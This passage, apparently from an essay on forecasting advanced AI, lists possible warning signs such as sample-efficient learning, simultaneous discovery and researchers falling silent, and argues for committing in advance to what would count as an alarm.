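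- **Learning takes much less experience.** A system learns an unfamiliar job from about as few examples as a person needs, and keeps improving over hundreds of tasks.
- **Several groups find the same method within months.** This would suggest that the idea is ripe and that no single company can keep it to itself.
- **Researchers go quiet.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly suspected a secret weapons project.

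None of these signs would be conclusive. The transformer's advantage was hard to see in small experiments, and researchers also go quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. People would interpret the signs more honestly if they committed beforehand to what would count as a warning. Commenters on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggest asking AI researchers what their own fire alarm would be and how much warning they expect it to give.
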